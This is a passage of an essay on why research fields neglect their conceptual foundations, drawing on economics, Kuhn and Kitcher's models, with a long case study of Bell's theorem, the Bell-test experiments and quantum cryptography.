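# Why research fields under-invest in conceptual foundations

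## What foundational work is and why it might get too little effort

The conceptual foundations of a research field are the definitions, assumptions and basic theory that its other work relies on. They include an account of what a measurement is in physics, what counts as a number or a proof in mathematics, and what a word like "intelligence" refers to in psychology. Most researchers learn these foundations as students and then build on them. A few try to repair or replace them. In many fields people complain that too few do this, because their colleagues prefer work that is quicker to do and easier to judge.

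That complaint is a claim of under-investment, meaning that a field puts in less effort than would do the most good, given what else that effort could achieve. A field with three people working on its foundations may need many more or none, depending on what they are likely to find and what else they could be doing. Economists and philosophers of science have given reasons to expect that fields will do too little of this work, but there are also respectable reasons for a field to leave its foundations alone.

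### Infinity before and after Cantor

In MIRI (2018), Nate Soares used the word "deconfusion" for research that lets people think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Soares was arguing for the institute's own programme, but his example is from mathematics.

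A ten-year-old, or a very good mathematician in 1700, might ask how 8 + ∞ can equal ∞, when subtracting ∞ from both sides gives 8 = 0. Without a definition of infinity, it is hard to say which step is wrong.

In the late nineteenth century, Georg Cantor proposed a definition of size that also works for infinite collections: two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Suppose we add eight new objects to the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8, then pair the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on. Nothing is left over, so the size has not changed, and 8 + ∞ = ∞ is true in an exact sense. The child's argument fails when it subtracts infinity from both sides, because "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer. Removing infinitely many whole numbers can leave eight, if we remove every number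 above 8, or infinitely many, if we remove only the even ones. Cantor's definition also let mathematicians ask questions they could not express before. Cantor proved that the points on a line cannot be paired off with the whole numbers, which means that infinities come in different sizes.

Soares's main point about the example is that clarity can be passed on, so a twenty-year-old student can think clearly about infinity without Cantor's gifts. Soares gives other cases, among them James Clerk Maxwell's mathematical language for Michael Faraday's electrical discoveries and Augustin-Louis Cauchy's overhaul of the theory behind calculus. These cases show that foundational work can be enormously valuable, but they are weak evidence of how often it is, because they are successes that an advocate chose in hindsight.

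### Basic, risky and novel research

Foundational work is easy to confuse with basic research, which is research done without a set application. Most basic research is empirical. A biologist who sequences the genome of a moss with no use in mind is doing basic research, but the work doesn't change the definition of a gene.

Foundational work can also start from an application. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, so Shockley went back to revise the physics of semiconductors. Richard Nelson recounts this in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006). As a young economist he had half believed that basic researchers know and care little about practical uses, and studying the transistor changed his mind. By 2006 he thought that most modern science, including oncology and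 computer science, lies in what Donald Stokes called "Pasteur's Quadrant", where people seek deep understanding to solve practical problems. The US National Academies kept the term "basic science" in *Funding a Revolution* (1999) but conceded that the label is unsatisfactory.

Foundational work is distinct from both risky work and novel work. Testing a tenth drug for a disease after nine others have failed is very likely to fail, but it would leave the field's concepts unchanged. A mathematician who writes careful definitions for a theory that already works is doing foundational work at little risk. Work can also be novel without being foundational, as when a chemist is the first to try a reaction but understands it entirely in textbook terms. Data on what researchers gain from risky or novel projects therefore apply to foundational work only to the extent that foundational projects are risky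 or novel.

### Why effort might fall short

A spillover is the part of a result's value that goes to people other than those who produced or paid for it. Cantor's definition was nearly all spillover, since every later mathematician could use it for free. Nelson set out the economic argument in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow gave it its best-known form in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow gave three reasons why firms in a free market will spend too little on research: the outcome is uncertain, the firm can keep only part of the value, and a result costs no more to use a thousand times than once. If tests show that a metal resists heat, a patent holder might manage to charge manufacturers who use the metal for that property, but would find it much harder to charge the next inventor, who reads the result and starts testing related metals. Knowledge that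 serves only as an input to further research is the hardest kind to sell and to value in advance, so Arrow concluded that basic research is "especially unlikely to be rewarded". Nelson likewise wrote in his abstract that the range of inventions basic research may contribute to is unpredictable but often large. The argument should apply even more strongly to definitions and basic theory, which are further from any product. But Arrow was writing about firms, and noted that universities, governments and private donors already pay for most basic research. Spillovers explain why somebody outside the market has to pay, but not why a physicist on a public salary would choose to measure something new over asking what a measurement is, since the results of both are free to all.

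Academic researchers work for credit as well as money, and by custom the credit goes to whoever publishes a discovery first. The sociologist Robert Merton described this custom, the priority rule, in 1957. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defended it as a way of allocating effort. A second team's success adds little for society, so it makes sense to reward only the first and let researchers spread out over different programmes. This defence works best when a discovery has a clear date and owner, which a clarified concept often lacks. In the 1880s, for example, Oliver Heaviside condensed Maxwell's twenty equations of electromagnetism into the four that students now learn as Maxwell's equations. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, found a related weakness, which is that the rule discourages replication by giving almost no credit to a scientist who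 repeats somebody else's experiment. Repairing a definition is similar, because it makes other people's results more secure but leaves the repairer with nothing new to announce. The parallel has limits, since a new foundation that succeeds visibly can bring great fame, as Cantor's did. The rule seems to give too little credit for the slow, shared part of the work.

Rewards also follow what employers can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks for an employer who can measure some only imprecisely and may be unable to observe others at all. The worker cares about the total effort, not how it is divided, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the rest. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect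 curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested. In the model, a flat wage can work better than a bonus for the measurable tasks alone, so the critics can be right. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the others that compete for the same hours become harder to measure. A university that promotes people by counting papers is in the same position as a school that pays by test scores, if papers on foundations take longer to write and their quality takes longer to show. The remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom derived is to put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only in the first. In research, that would mean separate posts for foundational work.

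Short contracts can also discourage foundational work. Many foundational questions take longer than a researcher's or funder's time horizon, which is how long they can wait for a result before a job, grant or deadline ends. Arrow observed that government research contracts cover costs whatever the outcome, which ought to protect people on slow projects. But the award of new contracts depends in part on past performance, and someone three years into a ten-year problem has little to show at renewal. Even if researchers are willing to take on slow questions, those who do may not stay in the field. If half the young researchers in a field choose such questions and lose their posts before they finish, those who remain will mostly be people who chose quick ones. This is a selection effect, a pattern that arises because some people or projects survive and others do not, whatever anyone intended.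 Arrow's discussion of insurance also suggests a reason to keep contracts short. Insurance weakens the motive to avoid losses, since an insurer cannot easily tell bad luck from carelessness. Similarly, a funder who waits ten years for a result cannot easily tell whether a researcher was unlucky or idle.

### An example with invented numbers

The following figures are invented to show how these pressures combine. A researcher can choose between two projects that cost the same. The foundational project has a 10% chance of producing a result worth 400 to society after ten years, and otherwise yields nothing. The applied project yields 2 at the end of each year for ten years. Society discounts the future at 5% a year, so 1.05 next year is worth the same as 1 today.

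The foundational project is then worth 0.10 × 400 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or about 24.6. The ten annual payments from the applied project are worth about 15.4. Society would do better with the foundational project at any discount rate below roughly 14.7%.

Now suppose the researcher receives, in salary, reputation and later grants, a tenth of the foundational project's value and half of the applied project's value. Suppose also that the contract ends after three years and that nothing after that counts for the researcher.

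| Present value | Foundational project | Applied project |
|---|---|---|
| To society | 24.6 | 15.4 |
| To the researcher, with no end date | 2.5 | 7.7 |
| To the researcher, on a three-year contract | 0 | 2.7 |

Either pressure alone is enough to reverse the choice. Without the contract limit, the researcher would have to keep about 31% of the foundational work's value for the projects to be worth the same to them. With the limit, no share is large enough, because the result arrives seven years too late. A funder who offered more generous credit but kept the three-year contracts would therefore not change the researcher's choice.

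If the chance of success is 5% instead of 10%, the foundational project is worth 12.3 to society, less than the applied one. The break-even point is a chance of about 6.3%, and below that a field is right to neglect the foundational project. In either case, the researcher on the short contract gets 0 from the foundational project and 2.7 from the applied one, so they choose the applied one whether or not the neglect is a mistake. Someone who sees researchers avoiding foundational work, and even knows exactly why, therefore can't tell from this whether the project's chance of success is above or below 6.3%.

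Even when one foundational project is worthwhile, a second may not be. If another team on the same question would raise the chance of success from 10% to 13%, its contribution is worth about 7.4, half of what the same people could produce on the applied project. Whether a field under-invests in foundational work depends on the value of additional effort, which can be small even when the work as a whole is immensely valuable.

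In practice, nobody knows the 10% probability. Nelson later thought that his early paper and Arrow's had both moved too easily from uncertainty to neat probabilities. In many real cases, he wrote, the people involved had not imagined the course events took, let alone assigned it a probability. Assigning one to a foundational project is especially hard, because part of the project's purpose is to find out what the right question is.

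### Kuhn's case for leaving foundations alone

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, thought that sciences progress largely because most scientists, most of the time, do not question the basics. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) called research within a paradigm "normal science". A paradigm is a shared framework that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, supplies puzzles for scientists to solve. Normal scientists do not aim to invent theories and are often intolerant of other people's. Kuhn admitted that this gives them "drastically restricted vision" but held that the restriction is essential, because confidence in the basics lets them study a few esoteric problems in great detail. Over time, this detailed work reveals anomalies that the framework cannot accommodate, which are the best available guide to where the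 foundations are weak. A field that reopened its first principles every year would never become precise enough to detect them.

On this reading, foundational work is best done after anomalies have accumulated, because they guide the people doing it and give other researchers a reason to listen. In terms of the invented example, detailed normal research raises the chance that a later foundational project succeeds, so it can be better to wait.

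The argument only works if a field has a framework sound enough to trust. Kuhn wrote that effective research scarcely begins before a community thinks it has firm answers to questions such as what the fundamental entities of its subject are and how they interact. A young field without such answers cannot cite him to justify ignoring the questions. Kuhn's account of how scientists choose problems is also less reassuring than his account of what those choices achieve. A puzzle, in his sense, must have an assured solution, and the really pressing problems often have none (his examples were a cure for cancer and a lasting peace). Choosing problems because they are soluble can lead scientists to study what is easy instead of what matters most, which is known as the streetlight effect.

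### Pursuing a theory without accepting it

A community can trust its framework while a few members try to replace it. Philosophers of science distinguish between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, traces the distinction to Larry Laudan in 1977 and illustrates it with Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers when much of the research favoured stomach acid as the cause. Their idea was well worth pursuing even though it was not yet fit to accept.

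New foundational ideas are nearly always in that state, so how researchers decide what to pursue matters a lot. Laudan's rule was to pursue whichever research tradition has been solving problems fastest. Fischer objects that a new idea has no record to judge, and that past success may not continue. Fischer also notes that the rate of progress depends on how many people are working. A line of research can look stagnant because researchers are all working on something they think is more fruitful, and if they follow Laudan's rule, they will continue to neglect it.

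A field may also benefit from having somebody pursue an idea even if pursuing it would be a poor choice for any particular person, given that person's training and prospects. Philip Kitcher studied this conflict with a small mathematical model, and his result is the best reason to doubt that self-interest always leads people to avoid neglected questions.

### How credit-seekers can spread themselves usefully

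In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give a single chemist the better chance. The chemists are all rational and disinterested, so they all use X-rays, and because only model-building can reveal this molecule's structure, they are "still working on the problem". In a neighbouring country the chemists are ruthless egoists who want a prize. If a method succeeds, each person using it is equally likely to win. As more of them use X-rays, each one's chance of winning that way falls, until some have a better chance with models. Wanting the prize therefore leads some of them to try the method that works.

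Kitcher first let a method's chance of success with *n* workers be *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the chance with unlimited labour and *k* measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. With *N* chemists in all, the split that gives the community its best chance puts (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k* of them on the first method. When *k* is large, the number of egoists on that method settles close to *p*₁*N*/(*p*₁ + *p*₂). In an invented example with 100 chemists, a *k* of 0.1, and chances of 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, the best split is about 53 to 47, which gives the community an 89.4% chance of success. The egoists split 68 to 32 and reach 88.7%. The high-minded chemists all work on X-rays and reach 60%.

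By the same logic, an ambitious researcher might take up a foundational question because the applied ones are crowded. The priority rule would then encourage foundational work, though a short economic argument can make it seem to do the opposite.

Kitcher's next case is less encouraging. In it, a method's chances rise slowly at first and climb quickly only once a critical mass of people is working on it. Assume the same invented numbers, except that each method needs 30 workers to reach its full potential. If all 100 chemists start on X-rays, one who switches to models has about a 0.1% chance of the prize, compared with 0.6% for staying. At least eight would have to switch together to improve their chances. Everyone therefore stays on X-rays, and the egoists do no better than the high-minded. Kitcher's solution was the autocratic laboratory, whose director can take a group of graduate students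 along when switching methods. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise held that a good division of labour depends on institutions inside and outside science, and not only on an invisible hand.

How well the optimistic version of the model applies to foundational work depends on two assumptions that Kitcher stated openly. The first is that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct, which was plausible for the structure of a molecule but is much less so for a proposed definition. The second is that the chemists have a fair idea of each method's chances of success. Kitcher defended this as an idealisation of the rough judgements scientists already make, such as that too many people are using a method. Scientists can surely tell when a method is crowded, but it is more doubtful that they can judge the prospects of an approach hardly anyone has tried.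 Without some such judgement, the fact that few people are working on an approach gives them no reason to try it.

Theory alone cannot establish whether a field neglects its foundations, or whether it is wrong to do so. Each historical case raises two questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether incentives deterred people from foundational work. Evidence from hiring, grants and publication can help answer it, as can testimony from people who stayed away. The second is whether more foundational work would have been more valuable at the time than what the same people did instead.

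## Quantum foundations: a neglected question that led to quantum information

Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at the scale of atoms, was ready to use by the late 1920s, but physicists disagreed about what it meant. The theory gives only probabilities for the results of measurements. Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg did much to shape the view, later called the Copenhagen interpretation, that a particle has no definite properties until somebody measures it.

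In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. Two particles that have interacted can become entangled, which means that the theory describes them only as a pair, and a measurement on one fixes the result of a matching measurement on the other, however far away it is. The three concluded that each particle must already have definite values for these measurements, which quantum mechanics leaves out. A theory that adds these values is called a hidden-variable theory. Bohr published a reply the same year. Kaiser (2025), in *Hippies, Bell tests, and a career studying quantum entanglement*, suggests that many physicists were satisfied because someone so eminent had replied, and not necessarily because his reply was clear.

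### How the debate moved to the margins

After the Second World War, military funding and public prestige filled American physics classes, and large classes left little time for questions of interpretation. Murgueitio Ramírez, in *On how Epistemological Letters changed the foundations of quantum mechanics*, cites a comparison of lecture notes from graduate courses in the 1950s, which found that classes averaging 13 students covered five times as much philosophical material as classes averaging 40. In some pre-war textbooks, nearly a quarter of the problems were essay questions, but by 1960 only about a tenth of problems in most textbooks dealt with interpretation. A lecturer with a hundred students can mark calculations much faster than essays, so teaching could shift away from interpretation even if nobody disliked the subject.

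In 1952, David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory, in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them so that the theory gives the usual quantum predictions. Most physicists thought that John von Neumann had proved such a theory impossible twenty years earlier. According to *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* (Freire, 2006), Wolfgang Pauli called Bohm's theory "artificial metaphysics" and Heisenberg called it an "ideological superstructure".

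The critics had a point that physicists had little reason to switch to Bohm's theory. It made no new predictions to test and did not make calculations easier. Albert Messiah wrote in his influential 1958 textbook that no further experiment could decide the controversy, which now belonged to the philosophy of science. That was reasonable given what was known at the time.

### Bell's theorem

John Bell, a young physicist from Belfast, read Bohm's papers and "saw the impossible done". When he went to Birmingham for his doctorate in 1953, he offered his supervisor, Rudolf Peierls, a talk on either particle accelerators or the foundations of quantum theory. Peierls chose accelerators, and Bell put foundations aside for ten years. He returned to the subject while on leave from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where he worked on particle theory and accelerator design.

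Bell first showed that von Neumann's proof relied on an assumption that a hidden-variable theory has no reason to satisfy. He then noticed that in Bohm's theory the setting of one instrument affects the result at another, distant one. In 1964 he proved that no local hidden-variable theory, meaning one without such influences, can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics.

The theorem is easiest to follow in a version from 1969 known as CHSH, after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. A source sends out pairs of particles, one to each of two distant detectors. For each pair, one experimenter chooses between settings *a*₁ and *a*₂ at the first detector, and another chooses between *b*₁ and *b*₂ at the second. With photons, the particles of light, a setting is the angle of a polariser. Every measurement gives +1 or −1. For each combination of settings, the experimenters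 multiply the two results and average over many runs. This gives the correlation *E*, which is +1 if the results always agree and −1 if they always differ. They then calculate

*S* = |*E*(*a*₁, *b*₁) + *E*(*a*₂, *b*₁) − *E*(*a*₁, *b*₂) + *E*(*a*₂, *b*₂)|

Suppose that Einstein was right, so that each particle carries an answer for either setting and nothing done at one detector affects the other. In a single run, call the first particle's answers *A*₁ and *A*₂ and the second particle's *B*₁ and *B*₂. The experimenters see only one answer from each particle, but all four exist, and each is +1 or −1. For that run, the combination is

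*A*₁*B*₁ + *A*₂*B*₁ − *A*₁*B*₂ + *A*₂*B*₂ = (*A*₁ + *A*₂)*B*₁ − (*A*₁ − *A*₂)*B*₂

If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. The total is therefore always +2 or −2, so its average must lie between −2 and +2. As long as the choice of settings is independent of the answers the particles carry, *S* can be at most 2 in every possible local hidden-variable theory.

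For suitably entangled photons, quantum mechanics predicts a correlation of cos 2*θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the polarisers. Suppose the first polariser is at 0° or 45° and the second at 22.5° or 67.5°. Three of the four combinations are 22.5° apart and have a correlation of cos 45°, or about 0.71. The fourth, 0° with 67.5°, has a correlation of about −0.71. *S* subtracts this last correlation, so it comes to 2√2, or about 2.83, the highest value quantum mechanics allows. These correlations mean that about 85% of the time, the photons agree in the first three cases and disagree in the fourth. Particles with ready-made answers would do so at most 75% of the time on average.

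An experiment could decide between quantum mechanics and a large class of rival theories after all, and showing this took only a few lines of algebra.

### The first experiments

Hardly anyone noticed Bell's paper. In the three years after it appeared, its only citation was in another paper by Bell. DiVincenzo and Fuchs (2019) recount in *Quantum foundations* that this second paper, which explained the flaw in von Neumann's proof, had sat in a journal's editorial office for two years by accident. Even Bohm and Louis de Broglie, the leading advocates of hidden variables, were slow to see what Bell had done.

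Shimony, who had doctorates in philosophy and physics, received a smudged, badly typed draft of Bell's paper from a colleague. In an interview used in *Entanglement and experiment, part 2* (2026), a history newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, he recalled thinking it was "another kooky paper". Then he reread it. Clauser, a doctoral student in astrophysics at Columbia University, found the published version in a library there. Working separately, both men concluded that no existing data could test Bell's theorem. Chien-Shiung Wu and Irving Shaknov had measured entangled photons in 1950, but at energies too high for any good polariser. Carl Kocher and Eugene Commins had used visible light at Berkeley in 1967, but only with the polarisers at 0° or 90° to each other, where quantum mechanics and local hidden-variable theories do not conflict.

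In 1969 Shimony and his student Horne opened a bulletin of the American Physical Society and found that Clauser had already announced the experiment they were planning. Shimony had earlier told Horne not to worry about missing the deadline for that bulletin, because nobody else was working on anything so "far out". They worked with Clauser instead of competing, and together they produced CHSH.

Clauser, who hoped to overthrow quantum mechanics, then moved to Berkeley and built the experiment with Stuart Freedman, a doctoral student. Calcium atoms gave off pairs of photons, and over about 200 hours the two men counted how often both photons passed through their polarisers. Instead of *S*, they used the counting rates to calculate a related quantity that local hidden variables limit to 0.25. Quantum mechanics predicted 0.301 for their apparatus. In 1972 Freedman and Clauser reported 0.300,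 with an uncertainty of 0.008, which exceeds the limit by about six times the uncertainty.

At Harvard, Holt and his supervisor, Francis Pipkin, got the opposite result. They suspected an error but could not find one, and never published the result. Clauser repeated their experiment, and Edward Fry and Randall Thompson ran a faster one in Texas with a new kind of laser. Alain Aspect's group in France later measured *S* directly, and switched the settings while the photons were in flight in a further experiment. The table gives the results as Freire reports them. The experiments used different quantities, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

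| Experiment | Limit for local hidden variables | Quantum prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and Clauser, 1972 | 0.25 | 0.301 | 0.300 ± 0.008 |
| Holt and Pipkin, 1973 | 0.25 | 0.266 | 0.216 ± 0.013 |
| Clauser, 1976 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.039 ± 0.009 |
| Fry and Thompson, 1976 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.046 ± 0.014 |
| Aspect and colleagues, 1982 (*S*) | 2 | 2.70 | 2.697 ± 0.015 |
| Aspect and colleagues, 1982 (switched settings) | 0 | 0.112 | 0.101 ± 0.020 |

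Some loopholes remained, such as the possibility that the detectors had registered an unrepresentative sample of the photons. According to Physics Today's *Physics Nobel honors foundational quantum entanglement experiments* (2022), three groups ran tests in 2015 that they could call loophole-free, and the results again agreed with quantum mechanics.

### What the work cost people

Clauser's doctoral adviser had told him to avoid such "philosophy". Clauser later said that the adviser, in letters of recommendation, warned employers not to hire him for quantum experiments because these were "junk science". In a letter of August 1972, Shimony told Clauser that the head of the physics department at San Jose had asked a colleague, Bernard d'Espagnat, whether Clauser's work was "real physics". Clauser found research posts but no faculty job, and moved on to other subjects. "I've never been a professor!"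 he said in Nobel Prize Outreach's *What a waste of time, now start doing some real physics!* (2022), an interview recorded after he won the prize.

However, Clauser was looking for work during the worst job crisis in the history of American physics. According to Murgueitio Ramírez, 1,053 applicants competed for 53 jobs in 1971, so nearly all would have failed whatever they worked on. Clauser also gave talks on Bell's inequality while he was applying, and he later came to think that doing so was naive.

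Klaus Tausk's case is harder to blame on the job market, because it began in 1966, before the worst of the crisis. Tausk, a young Brazilian physicist, circulated a paper criticising the orthodox interpretation. According to *The Quantum Dissidents* (Seth, 2016), a review of a later book by Freire, Tausk's adviser then refused to attend his thesis defence, the examiners nearly failed him, and his career faltered. Politics also played a part. The physicist Otto Frisch wrote to Tausk's father that anybody in the West who doubted the orthodox view was suspected of communism, though that view's fiercest defender, Léon Rosenfeld, was a communist himself.

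Funding was also hard to get. When Fry first applied to the US National Science Foundation, the reviewers did not object to his physics but advised against spending money on "fruitless pursuits". He next applied to a private foundation, stressing the conventional uses of his equipment and attaching a supporting letter from Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate.

Other physicists remembered things differently. Holt recalled a lack of interest at Harvard, but no hostility. The writer David Wick asked several of those involved whether the work had harmed their standing, funding or job prospects, and each said no. Freire, who read their letters, disagrees with Wick, and letters written at the time are better evidence than the memories of people whose work later became famous. But the harm to careers clearly varied from place to place.

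They also depended on how secure a person already was. Shimony had a position in philosophy as well as physics, and Bell earned his living from particle physics. When Aspect came to discuss his planned experiment, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent position. Aspect did, at a teacher-training school. This is a selection effect, since most of those who lasted were secure enough to take the risk, and nobody knows how many students took the advice to stay away.

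### Patrons and outlets

A few senior physicists supported the younger ones. Wigner, who had supervised Shimony's physics doctorate, argued with Rosenfeld's allies mainly because he feared their attacks would damage young people's careers. At Berkeley, Commins thought Clauser's experiment was a waste of time, but Charles Townes, one of the inventors of the laser, persuaded him to lend Clauser a student and some of his group's money.

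The community also needed ways to exchange ideas. In 1970 a well-known summer school at Varenna in Italy took the foundations of quantum mechanics as its theme for the first time. Many of its 84 participants had been working on the same questions but had never met. Three years later a small Swiss foundation started *Epistemological Letters*, a mimeographed newsletter for "open and informal discussion" of hidden variables. Its 36 issues, the last in 1984, carried more than 70 original contributions and over 120 replies. Bell published an important paper on locality there, which drew 16 responses over five years.

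The conventional journal *Foundations of Physics* started in 1970, but by 1976 fewer than 4% of its papers had cited Bell's theorem. Murgueitio Ramírez argues that *Epistemological Letters* mattered more because it welcomed half-formed ideas. But because it was informal, authors writing elsewhere often did not cite it, so citation counts show little of its influence.

The job crisis helped in one respect, by leaving some physicists with free time. In Berkeley, several of them, including Clauser, formed the Fundamental Fysiks Group, which met on Friday afternoons to discuss entanglement and sometimes telepathy. Kaiser found that nearly 90% of the articles on Bell's inequality by US-based physicists up to 1980 came from members of the group or from authors who thanked them.

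### Did *Physical Review* ban foundations papers?

In a popular version of this history, which the physicist Sean Carroll repeated in the *New York Times*, the leading physics journal for years had an explicit policy of rejecting papers on quantum foundations out of hand. In *Regarding Papers about Fundamental Theories*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2019) traced this claim through two popular histories to a July 1973 editorial by Samuel Goudsmit, the editor-in-chief of *Physical Review*. Both histories mentioned an exception for papers with testable predictions, which Carroll left out.

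In the editorial, Goudsmit complained about long, vague papers on fundamental theory with little mathematics, but he did not single out quantum foundations. He asked authors to show that their assumptions explained something new, revealed new relations between known results, or were simpler and fewer than those of existing theories. Bell had published elsewhere in 1964 because *Physical Review* charged authors by the page. Its sister journal, *Physical Review Letters*, published CHSH and the Freedman–Clauser experiment, and *Physical Review D* published Aspect's proposal in 1976, three years after the editorial.

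The story still has some basis. Clauser remembered a policy statement recommending that referees reject foundations papers unless they were mathematical and gave new quantitative predictions. Woit also found a letter from January 1976 in which Goudsmit described papers on the interpretation of quantum and relativistic phenomena as mostly "terribly boring" and often wrong, and said that most of them belonged in specialist journals. Woit thinks Goudsmit was struggling with a flood of bad papers, and suspects that those of Jack Sarfatti, a member of the Berkeley group, prompted the editorial. He may well be right, but a rule against bad papers can also discourage good ones of the same kind. There was no ban, and authors who could offer an experiment were welcome, but those who only wanted to clarify an existing theory probably had a harder time.

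### From a faulty thought experiment to quantum cryptography

The first practical result came from a mistake by Nick Herbert, another member of the Berkeley group, who thought he had found a way to send messages faster than light. Suppose Alice and Bob share a pair of entangled photons, and Alice measures hers with a polariser at either 0° or 45°. Bob cannot tell from measuring his single photon which angle she chose. But if a device made many perfect copies of his photon, he could find out by measuring the copies at different angles.

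In 1982 several physicists, including William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, independently worked out why this fails. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that a device given a combination of two states produces the same combination of the outputs it would produce for each state alone. A device that copies horizontally polarised photons (H) and vertically polarised ones (V) turns H into HH and V into VV. A photon polarised at 45° is an equal combination, H + V (leaving out a constant factor), so the device must turn it into HH + VV. But two copies of that photon would be (H + V)(H + V), which is HH + HV + VH + VV. Therefore no device can copy every state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem.

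The no-cloning theorem means that an eavesdropper cannot copy a quantum signal and send the original on undisturbed. Kaiser calls the theorem the linchpin of the first quantum encryption protocol, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984.

In 1991 Artur Ekert, a young physicist at Oxford, published a protocol in *Physical Review Letters* for sharing secret keys. It used Bell's theorem, the argument that had answered Einstein, to detect eavesdropping. Alice and Bob receive one photon each from a series of entangled pairs and choose their polariser angles at random. Afterwards they announce the angles publicly but keep most of the results secret. When they have chosen the same angle, their results agree, and these results become a shared key for encrypting messages. They reveal their results from other runs and use them to calculate *S*. If somebody had measured the photons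 on the way, the photons would have arrived with definite polarisations, and *S* could not be above 2. If *S* is close to 2.83, the key is safe.

Other uses followed. In 1993 Bennett and colleagues proposed quantum teleportation, which uses an entangled pair to transfer the state of one particle to another. Two groups achieved it in 1997, one led by Anton Zeilinger. China's Micius satellite, mentioned in a Caltech interview with Clauser, relies on entanglement between photons thousands of kilometres apart. In 2022 Aspect, Clauser and Zeilinger shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for their experiments and for "pioneering quantum information science" (citation quoted in Phillips and Dalibard, 2022, *Experimental tests of Bell's inequalities*).

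DiVincenzo and Fuchs repeat a saying that quantum information should be called "applied quantum foundations", which is partly true. Entanglement and Bell's inequality came from the foundational debate, and the no-cloning theorem came from an argument on its fringes. But Bennett and Brassard's quantum cryptography protocol does not need entanglement, and it also built on Stephen Wiesner's idea, from around 1970, for banknotes that nobody could forge. Without Bell, physicists would probably still have invented some form of quantum cryptography, though not Ekert's, and perhaps later.

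### Would more of this work have paid?

Ekert's paper appeared 27 years after Bell's. At the 5% discount rate used in the earlier hypothetical example, a benefit 27 years away is worth about 27% as much as the same benefit today. That weakens the case for foundational work, but quantum information may be valuable enough to justify it anyway. It matters more how much of the delay came from neglect, because having more people work on the problem would have shortened only that part.

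Probably no one could have run the experiment much earlier. Wu and Shaknov had entangled photons in 1950, but their data could not have tested Bell's theorem. Peter Milonni, in a letter to Physics Today (2025), says he asked the physicist John Wheeler whether anyone at the time had connected those data with Einstein's argument, and Wheeler knew of nobody. Kocher and Commins came much closer to a test, but they would have needed to do more than turn their polarisers. Clauser and Freedman ended up using almost nothing from Kocher's apparatus. They built more efficient polarisers and used light detectors that had only just come on the market. With more interest, the first test might have come a few years sooner.

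The theorem, by contrast, needed no equipment, and Shimony called it elegant but not very difficult. Einstein's argument was available from 1935 and Bohm's theory from 1952, yet Bell didn't prove the theorem until he took leave from his regular job. Nobody wrote to him about testing it for another five years. If neglect delayed physics by a decade or more, it probably did so between 1952 and 1969. After that, two groups had the same idea at almost the same time, and by 1982 eight teams had carried out eleven experiments, so one more researcher would have added less.

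Physicists also had other worthwhile work to do. Woit points out that in the mid-1970s particle physicists were completing the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and forces. Few of them would have done better to spend those years on the meaning of measurement. This fits Kuhn's view that a science can make rapid progress while most of its members don't examine its foundations.

Much of the work on quantum foundations led nowhere. In 1966 Bohm and Jeffrey Bub proposed a new hidden-variable theory with a testable prediction, and Costas Papaliolios at Harvard found it untenable within a year. The Berkeley group's interest in telepathy produced no physics. Physicists still do not agree on what a measurement is, or on how to justify quantum probabilities in the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. Some failures were useful, since Bohm's theory inspired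 Bell and Herbert's error led to the no-cloning theorem. But such links are easy to find in hindsight, and there is no list of the failures that led to no later advance.

People tell the story of Bell because it ended in a Nobel Prize, just as Soares chose Cantor because his definition of infinity succeeded. A fairer sample would include every attempt to revise the foundations of physics in the 1950s and 1960s, and most of them have no comparable result. Bell's success therefore cannot show that a typical foundational project is worth funding. The low cost of his project is better evidence. Bell wrote his papers during a single period of leave, and the first test took a postdoctoral researcher and a student a few years. At that price, funders could have paid for many failures for each success and still gained overall. It was therefore probably a mistake to have so few people on the question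 before 1969, though this doesn't mean that hundreds were needed.

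## Calculus: more than a century of results before rigorous foundations

Physics may have lost a decade or more because so few people worked on the foundations of quantum mechanics. Mathematicians neglected the foundations of calculus for far longer, but this seems to have done little harm. Calculus is the mathematics of rates of change, such as speed, and of areas under curves. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz invented it independently in the late seventeenth century. Nobody could properly explain why it worked until Augustin-Louis Cauchy in the 1820s.

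### Dividing by a quantity and then dropping it

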